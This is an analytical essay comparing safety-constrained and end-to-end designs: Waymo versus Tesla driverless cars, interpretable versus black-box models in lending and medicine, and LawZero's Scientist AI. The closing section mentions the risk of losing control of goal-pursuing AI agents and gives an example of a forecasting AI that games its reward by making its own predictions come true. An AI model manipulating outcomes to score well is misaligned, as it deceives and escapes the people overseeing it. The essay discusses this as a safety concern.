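Early driverless cars divided the job among separate programs. Perception finds the objects around the car, prediction estimates where they will go, and planning chooses a path. If a child steps off the kerb, perception reports a pedestrian ten metres ahead, prediction estimates her position over the next few seconds, and planning brakes. Engineers can inspect what each program passes to the next, so after a mistake they can tell whether perception missed the child or prediction wrongly estimated that she would stop. Cars built this way usually also have several types of sensor, detailed maps and a limited operating area.

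The weakness of this approach is that each program passes on only what its designers thought important. The perception program might report a pedestrian but not that she is looking at her phone. Engineers also have to keep dozens of programs working together as each one changes.

In the end-to-end approach, one neural network turns camera images into steering and braking. It learns which details matter by training on recordings of human driving, so nobody has to list them. More data and computation can improve the whole system at once. But engineers find it harder to tell why the car braked, or to show that it will always stop at a red light.

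### How far each company fits either description

Waymo began with many modules but has since merged most of them. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the old arrangement "modular spaghetti" and says that a few large models now benefit from the same scaling that improved language models. Waymo still rejects a pure end-to-end system as a "black box". A separate program checks every path the main system proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks those that break a limit or risk a collision. This checker is partly learned, so an inspector could not read it as a short list of rules.

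Tesla has described its driving software as end-to-end since 2024. Tesla's head of AI has argued that such a network does not have to be opaque, because engineers can also train it to output a three-dimensional picture of its surroundings or an explanation in words.

| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) | Cameras |
| Detailed maps | Yes, as one more input | Does not rely on them |
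| Main driving software | A few large learned models | One end-to-end network |
| If the software fails | A separate program can block an unsafe path | Remote staff sometimes drive the car |
| Driverless service | Limited to areas it has mapped and tested | Limited to certain cities |

Both companies therefore operate only in limited areas. As of November 2026, Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat taxi without a steering wheel, carried passengers without supervision only in Austin, Texas, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026).

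Wayve, a London company founded in 2017, also builds end-to-end software, but licenses it to carmakers instead of running its own large taxi fleet. In 2025 Nissan showed a prototype that combined Wayve's software with cameras, radar and a lidar, so end-to-end learning doesn't require a car to rely on cameras alone. Tesla's decision to use only cameras was a separate choice, and it makes the two companies' records harder to compare.

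### What a separate check can catch

A safety layer helps most when it makes different mistakes from the system it checks. Suppose the main system proposes a dangerous path once every 10,000 miles and the layer catches 99% of them. The car then takes a dangerous path once in a million miles. But suppose a tenth of the dangerous paths come from a mistake that the layer also makes, such as failing to recognise that a lane is closed. The layer catches none of those, so the car takes a dangerous path about once every 92,000 miles, nearly eleven times as often.

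Waymo's trouble on freeways may be an example of this. A program that checks speeds and distances can classify a path through a construction site as safe if neither it nor the main system has recognized that the road is closed. Waymo has not published enough detail about its safety layer to confirm this.

### Waymo's record on city streets

Over the 271 million miles, Waymo counted 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). This implies roughly 185 injury crashes instead of about 1,025. The reduction in crashes with serious injuries was 95%.

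According to its public safety data page, Waymo counts its own crashes from reports that federal law requires, regardless of fault. For human drivers, it uses police records and mileage from the same areas, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also adjusts the human injury rate upward, because the federal safety regulator estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police.

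The page's figures up to December 2025, when Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles, show how much the result varies by city:

| City | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human injury crashes per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 0.90 | 2.50 | 64% |
| Phoenix | 0.58 | 1.98 | 71% |
| Austin | 0.65 | 3.34 | 80% |
| San Francisco | 0.77 | 7.47 | 90% |
| All four | 0.71 | 3.90 | 82% |

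Waymo's rate hardly differs between cities, but the human rate in San Francisco is almost four times the rate in Phoenix. The overall figure therefore depends heavily on whether Waymo has estimated San Francisco's human rate correctly. The adjustment for unreported crashes matters less, since without it the human rate would be about 2.65 and the reduction would be 73%.

Airbag deployments are a useful check because Waymo doesn't adjust those figures for unreported crashes. They fell by 80–85% in every city. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 44%. This difference makes sense because a careful car can do little about a driver who hits it from behind.

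Outside researchers found a smaller but still large benefit. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, covered about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) reports that Austin was the exception. The institute is independent of Waymo, although Waymo's safety page lists the institute as a research partner.

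Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The comparison with human drivers is still fair in this respect because it covers similar streets, but it is weak evidence of how the cars would do elsewhere. Deaths are also too rare to compare with confidence. At the American average of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, we would expect only about three over the whole distance. The human average also includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars, so the figures do not show that Waymo is safer than an alert driver in a new one.

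Even with these objections, Waymo's cars very probably cause fewer injuries than the drivers they replace. How much their constrained design contributes to this is much less clear, because nobody has published a comparison of the same cars with and without the safety layer, the lidar or the maps.

### Tesla's short driverless record

Tesla started its taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car to intervene if necessary, and began removing these monitors in January 2026. In July, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reported the company's claim that its unsupervised cars had an almost clean record. Federal crash reports show a worse record. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) counts 24 crashes in nearly 2 million driverless miles through September, or about 12 per million.

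That number can't be compared with Waymo's 0.71, which counts only crashes with injuries. Driverless car companies have to report even slight bumps, and many of Tesla's crashes were no worse than that. In one, a car touched another vehicle at 0.4 miles per hour. EVWire put the average speed in Tesla's first 17 taxi crashes, up to March 2026, at 5.9 miles per hour, and other drivers caused some of them by hitting a stationary Tesla.

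Tesla's driverless crash rate seems to have fallen by about half between May–July and August–September, from roughly 20 crashes per million miles to 10. Motorhead, a newsletter critical of Tesla, describes a surge from three crashes a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September, but Tesla drove about three-quarters of its driverless miles in those last two months.

One of the 24 crashes caused an injury that needed hospital treatment. With one such crash in 2 million miles, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 2.8 per million miles. Waymo's rate is well inside this range, so Tesla's driverless cars might be safer than Waymo's or several times more dangerous. The top of the range is a little below the human rate in Austin, which is mildly encouraging for Tesla, although the human rate reflects the streets where Waymo drives.

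The two approaches differ most clearly in how often a person still has to drive. Motorhead found five Tesla crashes in which a remote employee was steering, three of them since the monitors left. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself. None of more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, describes a remote employee driving. Loynds adds that every remote takeover in Tesla's reports ended in a collision, but crash reports leave out takeovers that did not end in a crash.

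### How California made safety a condition of entry

American carmakers do not need federal approval before they sell a new driving system. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) told Fortune (2025) that it does not "preapprove new technologies or vehicle systems". Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA investigates afterwards. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout* that NHTSA was already evaluating Tesla's Cybercab the day after the car began carrying passengers. NHTSA later sent Tesla 21 requests about how it had certified the car, with answers due by 30 October, according to 苏 (2026) in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*.

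California is stricter and requires companies to get state permits to test cars without drivers and to charge for rides in them. Waymo and Zoox have the permits for paid driverless rides, but Tesla does not, so a passenger in San Francisco cannot choose a driverless Tesla even if it would be cheaper.

The state can also take permission away. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed section of a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to overtake highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic, and an officer swerved in front to stop it. On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, citing "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter explains in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that before returning to freeways, Waymo must prove that its cars can reliably handle construction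 zones and emergency vehicles, and that no date has been set for a decision.

Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in all five areas that had them. It had paused them once before, in May, and in June it told the federal regulator that its cars had entered closed work zones more than a dozen times. It had resumed the rides after a recall, which for a driverless car can mean new software, but the update evidently did not solve the problem. By the end of November it had issued two more recalls, one still without a fix, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

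Nobody was hurt in the freeway incident of 5 November. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes comes from a comparison that leaves out freeways, so it gave the state no evidence about safety there, and the cars could have a serious weakness on freeways despite an excellent average elsewhere.

The ban also shows an advantage of a limited operating area. California could ban freeway driving and leave the rest of the service running. In mid-November Waymo was still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). A regulator would find it much harder to specify which uses of a general assistant to stop.

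Crash reports provide grounds for using these powers, but only if companies report honestly and regulators publish what they receive. Tesla at first asked NHTSA to withhold parts of its reports as confidential. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* notes that the public learned of remote drivers' involvement only after Tesla's reports appeared unredacted.

California's rules, like the Safety Appliance Act, leave the design to manufacturers, so they don't require lidar, maps or a safety layer. These features may still help a company get a permit, because engineers can gather convincing evidence more easily when they can test a system's parts separately and know the area where it drives well.

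### Cost per vehicle and speed of expansion

Tesla planned to sell the Cybercab for $30,000, according to Armenio's *Tesla Robotaxi reports 14 incidents over eight months of testing*. Waymo doesn't publish what its cars cost, but in 2021 its chief executive compared the price of a fully equipped car to that of a Mercedes S-Class, which then started at about $110,000. Waymo's newer equipment should be cheaper because it has 13 cameras instead of 29 and four lidars instead of five.

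Suppose a Waymo costs $90,000 more than a Tesla Cybercab, and each lasts 300,000 miles. The Waymo then costs 30 cents more per mile, or $1.50 more on a five-mile ride. Remote staff can easily cost more than that. An employee who earns $30 an hour and supervises a single car averaging 15 miles an hour adds $2 a mile. Tesla would lose its 30-cent advantage if each of its remote employees could supervise fewer than seven cars while Waymo needed almost no remote staff. But Waymo also employs remote staff, who advise the car without steering it, and neither company publishes enough data for a proper comparison.

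By mid-2026, Waymo was adding about 50 million driverless miles a quarter, so about every four days it drove as many miles as Tesla's driverless cars had driven in total. Tesla was growing faster, but from a much smaller base. Between late July and the end of September, it averaged roughly 160,000 driverless miles a week, while Waymo averaged almost 4 million. If Tesla grew by 10% a week and Waymo did not grow at all, Tesla would match Waymo's weekly mileage in about eight months. Waymo is growing, and few companies sustain 10% weekly growth for long, but a lead of this size is not permanent.

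Tesla's larger business is driver assistance, which requires the owner to watch the road. It had 1.74 million subscriptions in the third quarter of 2026, 67% more than a year earlier, so an end-to-end system with a human as its safety layer is already much more widespread than Waymo's cars. These subscriptions bring Tesla revenue and driving data, but they do not prove that the software can drive without supervision.

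### Why Waymo leads

An early start is part of the explanation. Google began the project in 2009, and Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. But other companies that started early failed, including General Motors' Cruise, even though it also had a constrained design that used lidar and detailed maps. Cruise had received a California permit for driverless service, but in October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The state suspended Cruise's permits, in part for what it said was misrepresentation of the accident, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in 2024.

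Money was also necessary, because driverless taxis lose money for years before they earn any. But money does not explain why Waymo is ahead of Tesla, which had about $45 billion in cash and short-term investments in September 2026. General Motors had also spent more than $10 billion on Cruise.

Regulation seems to explain only part of Waymo's lead over Tesla. California's permit rules have kept Tesla out of one of Waymo's largest markets, but Tesla was also behind in Austin, where the law hardly restricted it. Texas long required much less of driverless car companies than California did. Waymo had driven 10.7 million driverless miles in Austin by the end of 2025, before Tesla had removed its monitors there.

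The remaining explanation is that Waymo could run its cars without a human driver several years sooner. A taxi company makes little money from a car that needs an employee in it, so reliability is a large part of what the customer is paying for. Driverless taxis differ in this from most markets where a safer design might compete. A taxi company has to deal with every crash, whereas the buyer of a chatbot may not notice a rare harmful answer given to somebody else.

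### Could a cheaper end-to-end system still overtake it?

No public evidence shows that Waymo's design is weaker than Tesla's within Waymo's operating area. Outside that area, Waymo is weaker because it offers no service, while a supervised Tesla can drive on most American roads. Waymo's safety tax is mainly the expense of sensors and maps, along with slow preparation, rather than a loss of driving ability. Its example is therefore not evidence that customers will accept a less capable product because it is safer.

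Waymo's lead could shrink if end-to-end systems become reliable enough to get permits everywhere. A permit sets a minimum safety standard, and once both companies meet it, passengers may choose the cheaper ride. Suppose Waymo has 0.7 injury crashes per million miles and a rival has 1.0, which the state accepts. On a five-mile ride, the chance of an injury crash differs by 1.5 in a million. A passenger who pays $1.50 more for the safer car is valuing preventing one injury crash at $1 million. Few passengers will do this calculation, and some of the people who would be hurt are pedestrians and cyclists, who don't choose the car.

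Increasing returns would not protect Waymo very well in that case. More cars in a city shorten the wait for a ride, which attracts more passengers, but a passenger can use two apps. Tesla also has a factory that can build more than 125,000 Cybercabs a year, and Wayve can reach the market through carmakers that already sell millions of cars.

The constrained design can also become cheaper. Apple already puts small lidar sensors in some iPhones, and wider use in other products could lower lidar's price, as phones and laptops did for batteries. The two designs may also continue to converge. Waymo has already adopted large learned models from the end-to-end approach, and Tesla could add sensors and an independent check if regulators demanded better evidence. Tesla's cars would then lose some of their price advantage, and Waymo might lose its lead, but passengers and pedestrians would still have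 the protection of a separate safety layer.

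## Whether regulated markets in lending and medicine choose interpretable models

An American lender that refuses somebody credit must give reasons, and doctors may have to justify a treatment to a patient or a court. These demands could protect interpretable models from competition in both markets. Lenders still rely heavily on such models, but most of the medical AI products that American regulators have authorised analyse images, usually with neural networks whose reasoning nobody can follow.

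### Scorecards and additive models

The simplest interpretable model in lending is the scorecard, which gives points for facts about an applicant and adds them up. In this invented example, more points mean a higher risk of default:

| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting value | −2.0 |
| Uses half of the available credit | +0.4 |
| Two late payments in the past year | +1.1 |
| Twelve-year credit history | −0.5 |
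| Total | −1.0 |

The formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns the total, s, into a probability, here about 27%. Without the late payments, the total would be −2.1 and the risk about 11%, so the lender can tell the applicant that late payments were the main problem.

Lenders usually calculate the points with logistic regression. In its basic form, this method gives every extra year of credit history the same number of points. A generalised additive model (GAM) is more flexible, because it fits a curve to each input and adds up the results:

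score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

The curve for credit history might fall steeply for five years and then level off. Anyone can look at it and judge whether it makes sense. Some versions add terms for pairs of inputs, because late payments may matter more for someone near their credit limit.

The usual alternatives for this kind of data are boosted trees, which combine hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. They are often more accurate, but nobody can read hundreds of trees at once.

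### The asthma pattern

In the mid-1990s, American researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks made the best predictions. On one dataset, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression had 0.77. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died as riskier than a random patient who survived.

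A less accurate system that learned readable rules then produced the strange rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true in the data, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. A model that used the pattern to decide who could stay at home might have killed some asthmatic patients.

The researchers could have corrected how the neural network handled asthma, but they could not tell what else it had learned, so they chose logistic regression instead for use with patients.

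About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a GAM with ten pairs of inputs on records from 14,199 of these patients. They also tested the method on a larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
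| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| GAM with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The GAM learned the asthma pattern too, but a doctor could see it on a graph and delete or redraw it. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the model's predicted risk, perhaps for the same reason.

An accuracy test would not have exposed any of this, because the test patients had received the same care as the training patients. A model that treated asthma as protective therefore predicted their deaths well. Caruana (2022) points out that the unrepaired model would suit a health insurer, which only needs to predict what happens under existing care.

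### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

A black box is a model that is too complicated to follow, or whose owner keeps it secret. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that organisations should not use a black box for serious decisions and then explain it with a second model. Nobody would need the black box if the explanation matched it perfectly. An explanation that matches 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user doesn't know when.

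Rudin also calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. She finds that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as age or income, and analysts have prepared them carefully. In a project on New York's electricity grid, the methods differed by at most 1%, and the team gained more by reading its models and correcting mistakes in the data.

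Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information. On data from one Florida county, three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS. The rules predict another arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three.

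The shorter model also gives clerks fewer entries to get wrong. If they get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one error. But while a company can sell licences for COMPAS, it has no obvious way to make money from three published rules. Liebowitz and Margolis expect the owner of a better technology to pay for its early losses, and these rules have no such owner.

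### The FICO challenge

In 2018, FICO, the company behind a widely used American credit score, held a contest for researchers using data on about 10,000 applications for credit secured on a home. The contest asked them to build a black box model and explain it, according to We Count's *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI*. Rudin's team submitted an interpretable model instead, and FICO gave it a special award.

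*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes the entry. The team sorted 23 facts about each applicant into ten groups, calculated a risk score for each group and combined the ten scores. The table shows the share of applicants each model classified correctly before and after the team divided each fact into ranges.

| Model | Original data | Data divided into ranges |
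|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 69.9% | 73.1% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Neural network with two layers | 68.4% | 73.1% |
| The team's model | – | 73.8% |

Preparing the data improved every model by more than the final differences between them. Those differences are too small to show that the team's model was the most accurate, but they support the team's claim that a lender would have lost nothing by choosing it. The team ran the comparison itself, on one small dataset.

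### What later comparisons found

Larger comparisons on tabular data (data in rows and columns) are less favourable to interpretable models. *TabArena* (2025) ranked methods with Elo ratings, in which the gap between two scores gives the expected win rate. The Explainable Boosting Machine, a GAM from the same line of work as Caruana's, scored 1,292 at its best, while the boosted-tree program LightGBM scored 1,532. With that 240-point lead, LightGBM should win on about four data sets in five.

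A method can often outperform others but only by a small margin. Choosing the best method for each data set would have reduced errors by an average of 14.4% compared with the Explainable Boosting Machine and 8.3% compared with LightGBM. For a lender that makes millions of loans, even this small gap could be worth a lot of money.

Researchers have since built scaled models for tabular data too. A tabular foundation model is a neural network that typically trains on a huge number of artificial tables and can then make predictions from a new table without further training. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports ratings on 98 classification problems. Among the models rated, which included no GAM, the best tabular foundation model scored 1,405, the best boosted trees 1,169 and the best linear model 949.

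Rudin's 2018 argument concerned models that analysts trained separately for each problem, whereas a foundation model is trained once and then used on everybody's tables, so its users share the training cost. That cost can be low. Cheng and colleagues trained their model in roughly 2,700–3,500 GPU-hours, or around $10,000 at an assumed $3 an hour.

Other results are better for interpretable models. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, tested a new GAM with pairwise interactions on 300 data sets. It came 11th of 29 models at predicting quantities and 7th of 32 at classification. They also tested models on regions of the data left out of training, and the GAM lost less accuracy than LightGBM on 18 of 22 data sets. This could matter to a bank in a recession, when borrowers no longer resemble those in its records.

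But that GAM has a term for every pair of inputs. With the pneumonia study's 46 inputs, it would have 1,035 pairs, whereas Caruana and colleagues used ten. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that many supposedly readable GAMs have curves too irregular to check against what experts know. On six data sets, Koike's much simpler curves were almost as accurate as the complicated ones.

Interpretable models can also take more work to build. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets and found that the methods designed to produce very short models took significantly longer to train. This is one form of safety tax, though it is probably small for a model that a bank will use for years.

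Images and text are much harder for additive models, because a single pixel means almost nothing and the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that GAMs lose accuracy when the answer depends on combinations of many inputs, and that deep neural networks generally do best where data are plentiful. Rudin accepts that deep learning is far ahead on images, but thinks designers can build some interpretability into deep networks without losing accuracy.

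### The duty to give reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires American lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. Lenders remain responsible even if another company supplies the model, as FedFin's *AI Adverse-Action Requirements* explains.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, applied this duty to AI in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) says that using a complex algorithm does not excuse a lender from giving accurate reasons. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024) says that lenders may tick a reason on the standard form only if it is the real one.

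On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, and its *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the 2022 circular. WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments* reports that the withdrawals included multiple items on refusal notices for AI credit models. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the CFPB said this was partly because it was cutting back enforcement that overlapped with other regulators' work. The Act still requires lenders to give reasons for refusals, and Venable expects state enforcement and private lawsuits to keep influencing how lenders build models (*CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents*, 2025).

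### Bank guidance and the EU AI Act

American bank regulators also changed their guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank will lose money by relying on a faulty model. Since 2011 they had asked banks to document their models and have independent staff challenge them. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced this guidance on 17 April 2026 and applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

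The new guidance is weaker than the old, and Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes another of the regulators as saying that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism". Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* notes that the guidance covers ordinary machine learning but excludes generative AI and agents. In July 2026, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* reported that the regulators planned to ask for information about the excluded systems.

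The European Union's AI Act treats scoring people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use of AI. Developers of these systems must manage risks, keep detailed documentation, and make sure that people can oversee the systems and understand their output well enough to use it properly. A person seriously affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it.

These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July (according to the law firm Cooley) postponed them. Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that the rules for credit scoring now start on 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the duties start in 2028.

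### What lenders use

Scorecards based on logistic regression became standard by the 1990s, and *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) finds that nothing has displaced them in regulated consumer lending. It says they have lasted because regulators accept them, their points are easy to read, and logistic regression produces probabilities.

The FICO score groups its data into five categories, with payment history counting for 35% and the amount owed for 30%. In AI Loves Data's *Solving Explainable AI Challenges For The FICO Score*, a FICO employee describes repeated tests to find how tightly to constrain the model while keeping it explainable. But FICO keeps the exact calculation secret, so the score is still a black box to the applicant.

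Some lenders use a complex model only to help build a simpler one. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) used boosted trees to pick the ten most useful facts about borrowers, then trained interpretable models on those ten. These models performed about as well as boosted trees that used all the facts in the data, nearly nine times as many.

### Do explanations made afterwards satisfy the rules?

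American law requires lenders to give accurate reasons but lets them choose how to calculate those reasons. A lender can therefore use boosted trees and calculate the reasons with a program such as SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs.

Suppose a black-box model adds 20 percentage points to an applicant's risk only if the applicant has both large debts and a short credit history. If the baseline is someone with neither, SHAP attributes 10 points to each factor. A refusal letter that names both factors would be correct, but the figures would mislead an applicant deciding what to do next. They suggest that paying off the debts would remove 10 points, when it would remove all 20.

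Chen and colleagues give an example of conflicting advice. The same person might be praised for using little credit and warned about having fewer than five accounts, and couldn't tell whether opening another would help.

The withdrawn 2022 circular had warned lenders who used such methods to check that the explanations were accurate, which can be difficult with a complex model. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* judges that explanations made afterwards do not make a model simple or transparent enough to meet the rules for European banks that calculate their own capital requirements, the money they must hold against losses. This is the best example here of a market where regulation favours models that are themselves interpretable.

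### What the FDA has authorised

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, keeps a list of those that use AI. The list had 1,614 entries in September 2026, up from 1,451 at the end of 2025, according to IntuitionLabs, a company that sells AI services. The FDA warns that the list is incomplete. About 76% of the devices listed at the end of 2025 were for radiology, and *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* (Singh, Bapna and colleagues, 2025) found that the most common use was measuring things in medical images. Neural networks do this work best, which explains why they dominate a strictly regulated market.

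The FDA asks for evidence that a device is safe and works. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* calculates that 96% of the 1,247 devices on an earlier version of the list came through a route called 510(k), which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale. That older device can itself be a neural network, so each neural network the FDA clears can make the next one easier to clear. American nuclear rules similarly developed around light-water reactors.

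The public evidence is often limited. IntuitionLabs cites an audit of 691 devices that found incomplete reporting of study designs, sample sizes and patient outcomes. Even a good accuracy study can miss a pattern like the one with asthma. Rudin describes a neural network that had learned to use the word "portable" on X-ray images, which described the machine rather than the patient's lungs.

American law rewards transparency in some medical software. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, certain software that advises doctors doesn't count as a medical device if the doctors can independently review the basis for its advice. But the exemption doesn't cover software that analyses images, which makes up most of the market.

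### How generative AI is entering medicine

The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) reports that, as of September 2026, the FDA had not authorised any device that used generative AI or a large language model. The FDA says in its *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* that it plans to identify devices with language-model functions in a future update.

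Hospitals already use language models for work that generally needs no authorisation, such as drafting a doctor's notes. This lets developers gain customers and experience with medical records before they have to prove that a model can diagnose patients. For now, the need for evidence protects older AI devices from competition with language models, but most of those devices are not interpretable either.

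### Regulated does not mean interpretable

None of the main rules requires a readable model, and a company with an opaque one can comply in other ways:

| Rule | How a company can comply with an opaque model |
|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Calculate accurate reasons after each refusal |
| American bank guidance | Test and monitor the model |
| EU AI Act on credit scoring, from December 2027 | Document the system, explain its output and have trained staff oversee it |
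| FDA authorisation | Show that the device is safe and effective |

These rules still favour interpretable models if they make opaque ones more expensive to use. Suppose an opaque model would let a lender with 100,000 loans avoid 200 more defaults a year, at $5,000 each, but checking and explaining it would cost an extra $300,000. The lender would gain $700,000 by using it. A lender with 10,000 loans would avoid only 20 defaults and save $100,000, less than the extra cost, so it would keep its interpretable scorecard. Compliance costs like these favour interpretable models mainly at small lenders, or where the opaque model is hardly more accurate.

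Rudin proposes a stronger rule, which would ban black boxes from certain serious decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The ban would probably have applied to the FICO data. But a company could avoid the ban by showing a small gain in accuracy, and tabular foundation models may make such gains more common. Her weaker proposal would require companies to report how accurate an interpretable alternative would be. This would at least show the size of the safety tax, and would remain useful as black boxes improved.

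### Would success in these niches help general-purpose AI?

Phone batteries helped electric cars because both products needed lighter, cheaper cells. Credit scoring gives less help to other kinds of AI, because the skills behind a good scorecard are of limited use for a system that writes text or analyses images. Bank staff who know how to challenge a model could apply some of that experience to language models, but they would need different tools, and the main attempts to make language models themselves interpretable come from outside credit scoring.

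Selling scorecards also leaves little profit to invest in research, because a scorecard needs little computation and free software can produce one. The most profitable part of the business is often data or a secret formula, and neither helps make other AI systems easier to understand.

So far, the clearer spillover is from foundation models to interpretable ones. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a foundation model that produces the curves of a GAM in a single step. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses foundation models to choose which pairs of inputs a GAM should include. A bank could use a large opaque model to find patterns and a small interpretable one to make decisions. This would make interpretable models cheaper and more accurate in lending, but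 it would also give the bank another reason to buy the opaque model.

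## Scientist AI and language models built to be interpretable

Scorecards cannot write software or summarise a court case, so they don't compete with general-purpose AI. Several groups are trying to build safer systems that could compete. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, founded one of these groups, the non-profit LawZero, in Montreal in June 2025. Its design, Scientist AI, comes from *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which warned that people might permanently lose control of AI agents that plan and pursue goals on their own. Other groups are building language models whose workings people can follow, or systems that come with mathematical proofs of safety.

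All of them are trying to enter a market where the leaders have far more money and are also making their own models safer.

### How Scientist AI would work

The core of Scientist AI is a neural network, the Predictor, that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for which the Predictor might return 0.05. Language models also calculate probabilities, but they do so for the next word in a text, so their answers reflect what people tend to write.

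LawZero would train the Predictor on much the same text as a language model, but would first separate facts from claims. Measurements, proven theorems and the outputs of computer programs count as facts. Almost everything else is recorded as a claim that someone made. For example, "The Earth is flat" becomes "somebody wrote on this website that the Earth is flat", which is true even though the Earth is not flat. The Predictor then learns to explain why the person wrote it, and the possible explanations always include that the claim is correct.

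Suppose a claim starts out as likely to be true as false, and any website is twice as likely to make the claim if it is true. If ten sites make the claim independently, the odds that it is true are 2¹⁰ to 1, a probability of 99.9%. If nine of them copied the tenth, the odds are only 2 to 1, or 67%. A system that imitates text has learned mainly that the claim is common. The Predictor should use the rest of its data to infer whether the sites wrote independently or copied.

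*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines the ideal answer as the Bayesian posterior, P(y | x, data). This is the probability a perfect reasoner would assign to statement y in context x after updating its prior beliefs on all the data. The real network can only approximate it. For hard questions, a second component called the Explainer suggests intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is.

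An honest answer in this sense can still be wrong. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) discusses an older distinction between an honest system, which states only what it believes, and a truthful one, whose statements are true. Scientist AI is designed to be honest, and its accuracy depends on its data and computing power.

### Training that ignores consequences

A forecaster can sometimes cheat by making a prediction come true. LawZero's example is a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then plays badly for Brazil. A powerful AI system rewarded for correct forecasts might learn to do something similar.

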